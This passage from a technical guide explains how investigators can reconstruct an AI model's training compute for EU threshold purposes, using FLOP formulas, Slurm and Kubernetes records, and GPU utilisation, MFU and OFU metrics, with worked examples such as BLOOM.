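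Freezing parameters reduces training compute. Erben and colleagues give the formula (2 × active + 4 × total) × D, where "active" means trainable. Elsewhere in the same annex, "active" means the parameters that a token uses in a mixture-of-experts model. If a team trains 1 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters, the formula gives 402 billion FLOP per token, a third less than the 600 billion that 6P gives.

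Even this formula may overstate the compute, because the backward pass must go through a frozen layer only if something below it is trainable. If the team freezes only the lower half of the network, that half needs only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Configuration files may not record which parameters were frozen, but the optimizer's state usually shows it, since the optimizer keeps running averages only for parameters it updates.

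### FLOP counts from software

Some training software keeps a running total of compute. Transformers stores one in the trainer state as total_flos, which Hugging Face describes as the number of floating-point operations "done by the model since the beginning of training". The trainer calculates this number instead of measuring it. For each batch, it calls a method of the model and adds the result to the total. A team that uses its own type of model has to supply this method.

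In version 4 of the library, the default method multiplies six by the number of tokens in the batch and the number of parameters outside the embedding table, so total_flos is mostly 6PD under another name. An investigator who finds that it agrees with 6PD has confirmed the token count and little else. The default has several weaknesses:

- It omits the attention term and recomputed activations.
- It counts every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, including those that a token doesn't use.
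- It charges the full six operations for frozen parameters.
- It leaves out the output layer if the model shares one vocabulary table. In a model with the proportions of the 2017 one, that would remove about 18%.

Like the step counter, total_flos returns to its saved value when training resumes from a checkpoint, so it counts repeated steps only once. OLMo-core keeps a similar total, global_train_petaflops.

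The investigator can make a new count with a profiler. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* intercepts each operation as the program runs and calculates its FLOPs from the sizes of the tensors involved. The investigator rebuilds the model from its configuration file, runs one forward and backward pass at the sequence length used in training, divides the count by the number of tokens in the pass, and multiplies by D to get the total. Because the count depends only on tensor sizes, the investigator can use PyTorch's "meta" tensors, which have sizes but no data, and so doesn't need a cluster even for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

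This count includes attention if the tool recognises the operation. An operation counts as zero if it has no formula and PyTorch can't break it down into operations that do, so a custom attention routine could drop out of the total without an error. FlopCounterMode's formula for standard attention also counts attention to later tokens, which a language model masks out, so its attention term is twice the size of the one above. For mixture-of-experts models, the meta tables may not work, because the choice of experts depends on the text. Running the profiler at a very short sequence length is a useful check. The result should be close to 6P per token, and a much lower one suggests that operations are missing.

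The *Flops Profiler* in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, profiles only the forward pass, which is a third of the training compute. It also reports multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which counts as two FLOP. An investigator who found a MAC count in a developer's notes and used it as the training FLOP per token would get a total six times too low.

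## Scheduler accounting and node allocation logs

The hardware-based estimate needs GPU-hours, the product of N and L. The scheduler is usually the best source for both, because it records when it allocated machines to each job and when it released them. These records cover allocated time, whether or not the GPUs were busy, so "GPU-hours" in this section means allocated GPU-hours unless stated otherwise.

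### The fields in a Slurm job record

Slurm keeps a record of every job, which users and administrators read with a command called sacct. The manual page, SchedMD's *sacct*, comes from the company that develops Slurm and lists more than a hundred fields. An investigator needs about ten of them:

| Field | What it holds | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AllocTRES | Resources that Slurm allocated to the job | N |
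| ElapsedRaw | Running time in seconds | L |
| Start, End | When the job began and ended | Matching the job to other logs |
| State | How the job ended, such as COMPLETED, TIMEOUT or NODE_FAIL | Why a stretch of training stopped |
| NodeList | Names of the machines (nodes) | Chip type |
| Restarts | How often Slurm put the job back in the queue | Finding hidden attempts |
| SLUID | A unique identifier for each attempt at a job | Removing duplicates |
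| Timelimit | The longest the job was allowed to run | None for L, though people sometimes use it |

For one job, GPU-hours are the GPUs in AllocTRES times ElapsedRaw, divided by 3,600. Three details can spoil this simple multiplication.

Slurm's accounting records may not show how many GPUs a job had. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, Slurm tracks processors, memory, nodes, energy and a few other resources by default, but it tracks GPUs only if the site's administrators add them. If they didn't, the investigator can multiply the number of nodes by the GPUs in each node, provided that jobs had whole nodes to themselves. The "billing" number recorded with these resources can't replace a GPU count because it is a weighted score that sites use to share the cluster fairly.

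Second, one GPU can appear twice. In a support ticket, SchedMD's *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, a user's job has a single RTX 3090, which AllocTRES lists once by model and once as a generic GPU. Adding the two entries gives two GPUs. (The billing number for that job is 28.)

Third, one job can fill several rows, because Slurm gives a separate row to each job step (a program that the user launches inside the job) and to housekeeping steps. Another job in the same ticket has four rows that each list the same GPU, so summing the column would count that GPU four times. The `--allocations` option shows only the row for the whole job.

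### Requeued jobs

When a node fails, Slurm can put the job back in the queue and start it again under the same job number, often on different machines. It keeps a record of each attempt, but sacct shows only the latest one by default.

*Node used for job not reflected in sacct* (Jeschonek, 2023), a support ticket, describes a log on one machine showing that a job started there and failed 78 seconds later, although sacct didn't list that machine for the job. A SchedMD engineer reproduced the effect by starting a job on node10, requeuing it and letting it finish on node11. The default sacct query returned only the row for node11, but adding the `--duplicates` option returned the rows for both nodes.

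For a large training run the missing rows can hold a lot of compute. Suppose a team trains on 1,024 GPUs and the database holds these records:

| Job | State | Elapsed (hours) | GPU-hours | Shown by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4101, first attempt | REQUEUED | 31 | 31,744 | No |
| 4101, second attempt | TIMEOUT | 48 | 49,152 | Yes |
| 4102 | NODE_FAIL | 10 | 10,240 | Yes |
| 4103 | COMPLETED | 40 | 40,960 | Yes |

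The default query gives 100,352 GPU-hours and the full query gives 132,096, so the default misses 24% of the total. The Restarts field would reveal the omission, because it would show a 1 for job 4101. Some of the missing GPU-hours went into steps that the second attempt repeated. They still count toward the total because the chips did that work, but only step logs can show how much was repeated.

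Large training runs can be interrupted hundreds of times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on up to about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were for planned maintenance or were triggered by operators, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54. Meta uses its own scheduler, but if a similar job ran on Slurm and every restart were a requeue, the default accounting query would show only one of more than 400 attempts.

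Meta also reports that effective training time stayed above 90%. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days takes 21.2 million GPU-hours, so up to 2.1 million of those could have been lost to interruptions and other overhead. That is about twice the GPU-hours of the whole BLOOM run.

The default query is narrow in other ways. It starts at midnight on the current day, covers only the cluster where the user runs it and, for an ordinary user, returns only that user's own jobs. A fuller query would be:

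`sacct --allusers --allclusters --duplicates --allocations --parsable2 --starttime=2026-03-01 --endtime=2026-04-01 --format=Cluster,JobID,SLUID,Start,End,ElapsedRaw,State,Restarts,AllocTRES,NodeList`

Sites can limit the time span of a single query, so an investigator may have to go month by month. A job that runs from 30 March to 2 April then appears in the results for both months. The investigator can remove the repeat by matching SLUIDs, which differ for each attempt. Matching job numbers instead would also remove requeued attempts, which keep the same job number.

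### From GPU-hours to FLOP

GPU-hours from different chips aren't comparable, so the investigator has to group the jobs by chip type before adding them up:

C = Σ N·L·H·U

This is the usual hardware formula, summed over all jobs. The scheduler supplies N and L and helps identify H, but U has to come from the metrics described in the next section.

If the site lists its GPU models in Slurm's settings, AllocTRES includes the model. Otherwise the investigator has to look up the machines in NodeList in the operator's hardware inventory. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John et al., 2025) describes the machines behind Teuken-7B, a model for European languages that a German consortium trained with Slurm at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Training ran on a module with 936 nodes, each with four A100 GPUs. Data preparation and experiments ran on another module, where some nodes have four V100s,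 an older chip. A record of "four GPUs for ten hours" therefore means different amounts of compute depending on the machine. The consortium also used clusters in Dresden, so a search of Jülich's records alone could miss jobs.

The inventory has to date from the time of the run. Operators replace machines and may reuse their names, so using a current inventory could match an old job to a newer chip.

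Li, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Permute-then-Adapt*, recovered their GPU-hours from allocation records and published them by chip, which makes a good small example. Their 30 fine-tuning jobs took 43.97 GPU-hours. With datasheet peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, the sum is:

| Chip | GPU-hours | Peak (TFLOP/s) | FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 35.74 | 362 | 4.7×10^19 |
| H100 | 4.17 | 989 | 1.5×10^19 |
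| A100 | 4.06 | 312 | 0.5×10^19 |
| Total | 43.97 | | 6.6×10^19 |

The H100s supplied 9% of the hours but 23% of the peak compute. Counting all 43.97 hours as H100 time would give 1.6×10^20 FLOP, more than twice the correct peak figure, and counting them all as A100 time would give a figure a quarter too low. The true compute is well below the peak figure, partly because the allocated time also covered setup, validation and saving files.

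The total at peak is an upper bound on the compute used. An H100 at full 16-bit speed does 3.6×10^18 FLOP an hour, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours. If complete records show that a developer used fewer than that for everything the total must include, the model is below the threshold whatever the utilisation was. With 8-bit arithmetic the minimum falls to about 1.4 million, so the investigator needs to know the number format first. The upper bound will be too low if the records leave out jobs that ran on a second cluster or jobs whose records the operator deleted.

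### How long the records last

SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual page for the accounting database's settings, describes a separate expiry setting for each kind of record. By default, Slurm never deletes any records. If the administrators set a limit of two months for jobs, then at the start of each month Slurm deletes the records of jobs that ended more than two months earlier. The records of the first jobs in a four-month training run would then disappear before the run finished.

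Slurm can save accounting records to a file before deleting them, but this is off by default. If administrators turn it on without choosing a directory, the files go to /tmp, which many systems empty when they restart. An operator who kept the files can load them back into a database.

*SlurmDB Archive settings* (Edmon, 2022) gives the settings of one site, which archives all its records and deletes them from the database after six months. An investigator who queried that database a year after a run would find no record of it, though the records would still exist in the archive. The first step is therefore to ask the operator which expiry and archive settings were in force and to request that it suspend deletion.

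Administrators can set different limits for different records, which affects what can be reconstructed:

- If job steps expire before jobs, the GPU-hours survive but the investigator can no longer split a long job into its parts.
- If jobs expire before usage totals, the database still holds total usage for each user and account. That gives a ceiling for a project, as long as the site tracked GPUs, but it can't separate the final model from everything else the account did.
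- If node events expire, the investigator loses the dates when machines were out of service.

Node events help explain gaps in a run. SchedMD says they cover machines that were down or "drained" (withdrawn from use), but not temporary states, such as when a machine is finishing its last job before withdrawal. Each machine also has its own log, which may be kept for more or less time than the central database, depending on the operator. The log in Jeschonek's ticket held the job number and the program's start and stop times. If the accounting records are gone, logs like these from every machine could still give N and L, though collecting them is slow.

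### Kubernetes

Many companies train on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. It was built mainly to keep services running and has no equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run on the same machine. While a pod exists, its record holds the number of GPUs it requested, the machine's name and the time it started. Labels on the machine often give the GPU model.

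Deleting a pod also deletes its record. Teams often set finished jobs to be deleted automatically, which removes their pods. If a container crashes and restarts inside the same pod, Kubernetes counts the restarts but keeps start and end times for only the current and previous attempts, so after 12 restarts the times of the first 11 attempts are missing.

Kubernetes also produces events, short messages that record, for example, that it placed a pod on a machine or that an image failed to load. By default it deletes them after one hour. An investigator who arrives a week later has to rely on copies the operator kept elsewhere, such as a monitoring database that regularly recorded which pods existed and how many GPUs they had, and perhaps on cloud bills. Without those copies, the investigator can't recover GPU-hours for individual runs from Kubernetes.

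### What the job did

A complete set of job records shows which machines were allocated to which users and when, but not what the jobs computed, how heavily they used the chips or which model they were for.

Slurm records a job's name, working directory and launch command, which can hint at what the job trained. But the user chooses these, and a job called "test2" may have trained the final model. The batch script is far better evidence, since it usually names the training configuration and the checkpoint folder. Slurm can store the script and the job's environment settings, but only if the site's administrators have enabled this. Otherwise the investigator has to match the job's times and machines to the training logs.

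The State field is easy to misread. COMPLETED means the program exited without reporting an error, so a job that trained nothing can also be marked COMPLETED. TIMEOUT often marks a healthy job in a chain, such as one that saved a checkpoint when its time ran out but didn't exit soon enough.

Slurm can also store a GPU utilisation figure for each job. Robertson (2024), in *Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*, found no documentation of its units but concluded from Slurm's source code that it appears to be a percentage from NVIDIA's software. Such a percentage measures the share of time a GPU is busy, so it can't be used as U.

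Public cluster traces have the same limits. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, analysed six months of jobs from Acme, a datacentre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory with 4,704 A100s, and published the trace. Its job records give:

- a job number and an anonymised user
- the numbers of nodes, GPUs and processors
- the type of work and how the job ended
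- the times when the user submitted it and when it started and ended.

These fields are enough to calculate GPU-hours for each job, and every GPU is an A100. But they don't identify any AI model.

The trace can be used to estimate an upper limit on the whole site's compute. From March to August 2023, its 4,704 A100s had 20.8 million GPU-hours available, or 2.3×10^25 FLOP at 16-bit peak. If every chip had run continuously at 40% of its peak, the datacentre would have performed about 9×10^24 FLOP in those six months, just under the EU's threshold for a single model.

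### When allocated time isn't training time

People without access to accounting records sometimes estimate compute from the time a job requested, which can overstate what it used. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports two baseline experiments that each ran on two H100s, with allocations of 20 to 24 hours. The jobs finished in 11 to 12 hours and used about 45 H100-hours in total, whereas the requested time would have given 80 to 96. For the main experiment, the paper's table counts the full 20 hours requested, because it uses elapsed or requested time depending on which records were available. An investigator should therefore check which one a published figure uses.

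One allocation can cover several tasks. The main experiment was allocated three H100s, two for training and one for evaluation, so 20 of its 60 allocated GPU-hours were for evaluation, which the European Commission's rule excludes. The scheduler records the two tasks separately if the team launched them as separate job steps. If one script ran both in a single step, the scheduler has only one row for them, and the split has to come from the script or the training log. A long allocation can also hide restarts, because a script that relaunches the training program after each crash produces many run segments inside one job.

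**Chained jobs.** A run on a cluster with time limits, such as the Apertus run, consists of many jobs with different numbers, and missing one makes the total too low. The investigator can sort all of the account's large jobs by start time and look for gaps that node failures or maintenance don't explain. The chain may also include extra jobs, because if a team rolled back to an old checkpoint and continued from there, the records contain both the abandoned stretch and its replacement. Agarwal and colleagues say that failed, cancelled and relaunched jobs added to their project's compute, but their table leaves these jobs out.

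Teams often keep spare nodes so that a run can restart quickly after a failure. If a job requests 130 nodes but trains on 128, its scheduler record overstates training GPU-hours by 1.6%. BLOOM's team kept four spare nodes for the 48 in use, and counting them would add 8% to its training GPU-hours.

**Idle reservations.** A reservation sets machines aside for a group whether or not it has a job to run. Slurm stores reservations separately from jobs, and a job's record shows which reservation it used. Only the jobs' GPU-hours count toward the total. Subtracting them from the reserved GPU-hours gives the idle time, which also helps check whether any jobs are missing.

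**Shared GPUs.** When small experiments share a GPU, their run durations can add up to more than the time the GPU was in use. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained ten small models at once on a shared machine. The run durations sum to 105.33 hours, but all ten runs fall within an 11.19-hour window. If one GPU did all the work, as Lee and colleagues assume, the runs used at most 11.19 GPU-hours, and adding the durations would overstate this by a factor of at least nine. If each run had its own GPU, the total would be 105.33 GPU-hours. Run durations alone aren't enough to tell which is right, and Lee and colleagues had no complete allocation records to check.

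Investigators can avoid double-counting shared GPUs by adding up allocations instead of runs. In an ordinary Slurm set-up, the record of a job that holds one GPU shows one GPU, however many programs share it. If the operator lets several jobs share a GPU, the investigator has to list the periods when each physical GPU was in use and merge those that overlap. Kubernetes records need particular care because a cluster's operator can make one GPU appear as several. If a machine with 8 GPUs offers 80 slots and ten pods each hold one slot for an hour, the pods' records add up to ten GPU-hours, though all ten pods may have shared one GPU for that hour.

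Large pretraining runs rarely share chips, so this error mostly affects fine-tuning, evaluation and research jobs.

### BLOOM's GPU-hours

BLOOM was trained in 2022 on a French public supercomputer. It is a good test case because its developers published its GPU-hours, speed and token count. Their paper, *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2022), reports 1,082,990 GPU-hours on 384 A100s, equivalent to 117.5 days on all of them.

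That is close to the calendar length of the run, from 11 March to early July. The figure therefore looks like the number of training GPUs times the length of the run, including any downtime but not the spare nodes. A sum over job records would probably be a little lower, because it would omit the gaps between jobs.

BLOOM's developers reported a speed of 150 to 156 TFLOP/s per GPU. Applying it to all the GPU-hours gives:

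1,082,990 × 3,600 × 150×10^12 ≈ 5.8×10^23 FLOP

At 156 TFLOP/s the result is 6.1×10^23. The architecture formula gives a much lower figure. The team had planned for 341 billion tokens and added 25 billion near the end, for a total of 366 billion:

6 × 176×10^9 × 366×10^9 ≈ 3.9×10^23 FLOP

The hardware figure is 51–57% higher, far outside the Commission's 30% margin.

Recomputed activations explain most of the gap. BLOOM's training code was a version of Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, which calculates speed from the model's design and the time each step takes. BLOOM's team recomputed activations, and the code counts the extra forward pass this requires, so the calculated speed reflects 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Removing the extra pass, a quarter of the total, reduces the hardware figure to between 4.4×10^23 and 4.6×10^23 FLOP.

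The rest is mostly time when the run wasn't training at the quoted speed. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 366 billion tokens need 5.2×10^23 FLOP, which 384 GPUs would finish in 100 to 104 days. The GPU-hours cover 117.5 days, 14 to 18 days more than that.

Hardware failures account for only a small part of that. The team reports one or two GPU failures a week and a checkpoint every three hours. Each failure would force the run to repeat an hour and a half of steps on average, so 17 weeks of failures would add one or two days, plus the time to restart. A software bug and full disks also stopped training for 5 to 10 hours at a time. Slower stretches, evaluation and saving checkpoints could make up the remainder, but measuring how much each contributed would require the run's step-by-step log.

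The architecture figure is better for the Commission's purposes because the Commission's rule excludes recomputed activations. Attention adds only about 1% for a model this wide trained on 2,048-token sequences. Dividing 3.9×10^23 by the GPUs' peak output over 1,082,990 GPU-hours gives a utilisation of 32%, while the quoted speed suggests 48–50%. Someone with the GPU-hours and a speed from the training log, but not the token count, would have overstated BLOOM's compute by half, even with correct arithmetic.

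BLOOM's published energy use was calculated from its GPU-hours, so it can't serve as a separate check on them. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) reports that the GPUs used 433 MWh of electricity in training. At 400 W, the maximum power rating of this type of A100, 1,082,990 GPU-hours comes to 433,196 kWh. Working back from the energy figure therefore returns the same GPU-hours, along with any error in them.

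Measured energy use would be independent evidence of a run's compute. Slurm has a field for the energy each job consumed, but SchedMD warns that it reflects the job's real consumption only if the job had its machines to itself. Pretraining jobs normally do, so the field is worth requesting if the site had energy measurement switched on during the run.

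## Throughput and utilisation metrics

Scheduler records don't include U, the run's average share of peak speed. People use three different quantities for U, and the easiest to find is the wrong one to use.

| Quantity | What it measures | Where to find it | Can it serve as U? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which the GPU was running anything | Monitoring database | No, but it sets a ceiling on U |
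| Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) | Useful FLOP/s as a share of the peak, calculated from the model's design and speed | Training log | Yes, if the FLOP count per token is right |
| Overall FLOP utilisation (OFU) | Share of the peak, estimated from the chip's own counters | Monitoring database, if the operator collected those counters | Yes, after subtracting work that the rule excludes |

### GPU utilisation

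Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for a cluster setup toolkit, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (GPU programs) were executing, so a kernel that is waiting for data counts as much as one that is multiplying matrices at full speed.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured how far this can mislead. To test whether MFU could predict power use, they did almost 3,000 single-GPU training runs at the Technische Universität Berlin. They used six types of GPU and varied the model, number format, text length and batch size, from 1 to 128 sequences.

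With one sequence per batch, MFU was about 1%, while GPU utilisation on NVIDIA's chips was 40–55%. With 128 sequences, MFU was 28–44%, depending on the chip, and GPU utilisation had levelled off near 90%. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilisation was 100% at every batch size, because its counter registers only whether the chip is active.

Using the NVIDIA readings as U would overstate compute by a factor of two or three at the largest batch size and about forty or more at the smallest. The ratio changes with the workload, so no fixed correction works. The 1% figure comes from small models on single GPUs. A large pretraining run is unlikely to stay that low for long, but a GPU utilisation log would not show it if one did.

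The log still puts an upper limit on U, because a GPU that runs nothing does no arithmetic. If GPU utilisation averaged 50%, U was at most 50%. The log also shows when the machines were idle, but it can't separate two programs that share a chip. Erben and colleagues warn that a GPU might be training one model while generating text with another.

### MFU

Training software, or an investigator with its logs, can calculate MFU from the speed of training:

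MFU = tokens per second per GPU × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) includes every number needed to calculate GPU utilisation. Their company, Gnani.AI, continued the pretraining of an NVIDIA model on 256 H200 GPUs, partly to improve its performance in Indian languages. Each step in the main phase processed 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The median step took 6.05 seconds, so each GPU processed about 10,800 tokens a second. At 22.79 billion FLOP per token, each GPU performed 247 TFLOP/s, which is 25% of the H200's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

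Token speed alone is a poor measure of utilisation. When the team trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens in a later phase, each GPU processed 39% fewer tokens per second, but MFU rose to 27% because attention over longer sequences raised the compute to 40.91 billion FLOP per token.

An MFU calculated this way can't provide an independent check on the architecture-based estimate. The peak speed, H, appears in the hardware formula and again in the denominator of MFU, so it cancels out:

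N·L·H·U = GPU-hours (in seconds) × tokens per second per GPU × FLOP per token

The first two terms on the right multiply to the number of tokens, so the result is the architecture-based estimate again. It uses the same FLOP count per token, so it includes any mistake in that count.

An investigator can still use the speed to check the recorded GPU time. Gnani's main phase lasted 58,084 steps, which at 6.05 seconds each would take 98 hours, or about 25,000 GPU-hours. If the scheduler's records showed 35,000, the investigator would need to explain the other 10,000, which might have come from restarts, evaluation or jobs that didn't belong to the run.

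Gnani's median, like the quoted speeds for Olmo 3 and BLOOM, probably overstates the average speed over the whole allocation. Raj and colleagues logged every tenth step and left out the first 50, and their slowest logged step in the main phase took 16.73 seconds.

Idle time may not appear in a step log. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a job at Argonne National Laboratory that trained for 37 steps, then hung for 30 minutes without an error message while still holding its machines. Multiplying all the allocated time by the MFU of the 37 steps would count half an hour of arithmetic that the GPUs didn't do. The investigator can correct this by either leaving the gap out of L or counting it as zero when averaging U.

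MFU also leaves out the work of updating the weights, which is normally tiny but depends on the optimizer. In Foreman's test of a 2-billion-parameter model, each GPU processed 7,245 tokens a second with AdamW and 4,556 with Muon, which does extra matrix multiplications at each update. MFU would be 37% lower with Muon, even though the GPUs spent some of the extra time on arithmetic. The effect would be much smaller in a large pretraining run, which spreads each update over far more tokens than the test's batches of 48 sequences.

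An investigator should check which FLOP count the software used. The common formula from Enskat and Wiesner doubles the attention term, which can raise the logged MFU considerably for a narrow model trained on long texts.

### OFU

In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and three colleagues, all at NVIDIA, propose a measure that needs no information about the model. They derive it from how NVIDIA's chips work.

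An H100 contains 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each one has tensor cores, which do nothing but multiply matrices, and slower general-purpose cores. In each clock cycle, a block's tensor cores can do 4,096 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose cores can do 256 in 32-bit numbers. The tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz, or 1.83 billion cycles a second, so the chip's peak is:

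132 × 4,096 × 1.83×10^9 ≈ 989×10^12 FLOP/s

A real program falls short of this because the tensor cores sit idle in some cycles and because the chip runs fewer cycles per second than its maximum. The GPU reports both. Tensor pipe activity is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores were working, and the clock speed shows how many cycles there were. Multiplying the two shares gives OFU:

OFU = tensor pipe activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

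If the tensor cores were active in 40% of cycles and the clock averaged 1,500 MHz, OFU would be 0.40 × 1,500 ÷ 1,830, or 33%.

Tensor activity alone isn't enough to determine throughput. In a test in NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its monitoring software, an A100 running an artificial load of matrix multiplications showed 93% tensor activity but reached only about 253 TFLOP/s, 81% of its 312 TFLOP/s peak. A clock at 87% of its maximum would account for the difference.

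The same software offers other counters that are poor substitutes. "SM activity", for example, includes time when a multiprocessor was only waiting for memory.

Leaving out the general-purpose cores makes little difference, since matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the FLOP in a typical transformer layer. Using the wrong maximum clock is a more likely mistake. The rest of an H100 can run at 1,980 MHz, and dividing by that instead of 1,830 MHz makes OFU almost 8% too low.

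### Testing OFU on known work

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, for which they could calculate the true utilisation. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK FLOP, so the time it takes gives the share of the chip's peak throughput achieved. They tested seven combinations of chip (H100 or GB200) and number format, and for each combination ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for five minutes each.

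OFU was usually too high. The average error ranged from 0.6 percentage points for 8-bit numbers on the GB200 to 3.5 points for TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, on the H100. For 16-bit numbers on the H100 it was 1.9 points, and 96% of the estimates were within 5 points.

The main cause is padding. GPUs split matrices into fixed-size tiles and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, and the tensor cores process the zeros too. For matrices with sides of at least 4,096, this added 2–3% to the FLOP count on average when the sides were multiples of 128, and about 5% when they weren't. For sides below 512, it could add more than 50%.

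After a correction for the padding, the average error was at most 1.2 points in every combination. But the correction requires a detailed profile of each multiplication, which an investigator is unlikely to have after a run.

Very low precision adds another few per cent to OFU's error. On the GB200, OFU implied that large 4-bit multiplications ran 6.75 times as fast as TF32 ones, but the measured speedup was 6.10 times, so OFU overstated the gain by 11%. For 16-bit numbers, it overstated the gain by only 4%.

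Taking readings at intervals adds very little error to OFU. The chip averages tensor activity over each interval but reports clock speed only at the moment of the reading, and on one H100 the clock speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during a single steady task. Even so, in a 50-minute test with one reading every 30 seconds, the resulting uncertainty in OFU was under a quarter of a point.

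### Testing OFU on production jobs

Pedersen and colleagues then compared OFU with the MFU that training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. Mean MFU was 25.1% and mean OFU was 25.0%, but the two figures for each job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation across jobs was 0.53.

An error of 6.2 percentage points on a mean of 25% is a relative error of about 25%, which carries through to the FLOP estimate. That would use up most of the European Commission's 30% margin, before counting any error in the GPU-hours.

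The table converts the gaps for ten of the thirteen job sizes in the study:

| GPUs in the job | Jobs | Mean MFU (%) | Average gap (points) | Gap relative to mean MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1 | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0 | 4.1 | 12% |
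| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11% |

For jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the gap was 2–12% of MFU. This is encouraging for anyone investigating a large run, but size may not be the reason, since the 64-GPU jobs did about as well as the 5,888-GPU ones. Only 26 people ran these jobs, so a size group may contain many copies of a few models, and any error the software makes in counting a model's FLOP would be repeated across its copies.

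The mean MFU figures also show the risk of assuming a value for U. The nine largest jobs averaged 13.6%, which is below Erben and colleagues' entire range. Assuming 40% for those jobs would roughly triple the estimate of their compute.

The longest test covered 711 hours of pretraining on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The moment-by-moment correlation between OFU and MFU was 0.72. It rose to 0.98 when both were averaged over each of the run's 174 jobs, because short-term noise cancelled out. For estimating a total, bias matters more than correlation, since two measures can be closely correlated even if one is always a third higher. In this test, the average difference was within one point.

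At this scale, a difference of one percentage point in utilisation can determine which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. The run used 4.4 million GPU-hours, which would have given a peak output of 3.9×10^25 FLOP if the GPUs had worked in 16-bit precision throughout. At 25% of that peak, the model would be just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and at 26% it would be just above.

### When the training software miscounts

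Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the training software. One job trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs and reported an MFU of 54.27%, but its OFU was 25.58%. The reported MFU made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on NVIDIA's clusters. The model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated FLOP as if the experts worked on all 2,048. Correcting the formula lowered MFU to 18.45%.

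The logged figure was therefore almost three times too high. The counters were much closer, but an investigator who used OFU to estimate this model's compute would still overstate it by 39%, which is outside the Commission's margin. Pedersen and colleagues put the error at 27.9% because they divide the gap by OFU rather than by the corrected figure. Padding or recomputed activations might account for some of the gap.

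The second mistake affected models that mix different kinds of layer. The software counted every layer as standard attention plus a dense feed-forward block, which gave an MFU of 24.51% against an OFU of 15.56%. After a correction, later runs of a similar model had an MFU of about 18%, within a percentage point of their OFU.

These mistakes affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Without them, the correlation between MFU and OFU rises from 0.53 to 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently come from miscounted FLOP, not from errors in OFU. That is true of the cases they traced, but about a sixth of the remaining jobs had gaps of more than 10 points. The MFU and OFU averages for all 608 jobs are nearly identical partly by luck, since the miscounts inflated the MFU average.

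An investigator should therefore treat a logged FLOP/s figure as a calculation. The software measures how long each step takes, but the FLOP count comes from a formula. The safest approach is to keep the step times, discard the logged FLOP/s and MFU, and recalculate the FLOP per token from the model's configuration file. This matters most for new model designs, because the formulas in training software have often not been updated for them.

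Many jobs have no logged MFU. When NVIDIA reviewed a group of its own clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported it, and adding it to the others would have meant changing each team's training code. Measured MFU averaged about 20%, below the 35–50% that the company considers healthy. For the jobs that didn't report MFU, counters were the only direct evidence of U.

### Number formats and peak speed

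OFU measures the fraction of time the tensor cores were working, regardless of number format, but the FLOP they did in that time depends on the format. An H100's peak is 495 TFLOP/s in TF32, 989 in 16-bit formats and 1,978 in FP8, an 8-bit format. An OFU of 33% can therefore correspond to 163, 326 or 653 TFLOP/s.

A run on 1,024 H100s for 30 days uses 737,280 GPU-hours. At an average OFU of 33%, the GPUs do 8.7×10^23 FLOP if the run uses 16-bit numbers, or 1.7×10^24 if it uses FP8. The number format has to come from the training configuration, because OFU would be 33% either way. NVIDIA's "FP16 activity" counter doesn't identify the format either, because it tracks circuits other than the tensor cores.

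Many runs mix formats. Pedersen and colleagues define an effective peak, which divides the total FLOP by the time the chip would need to do them at peak speed:

Effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak in that format)

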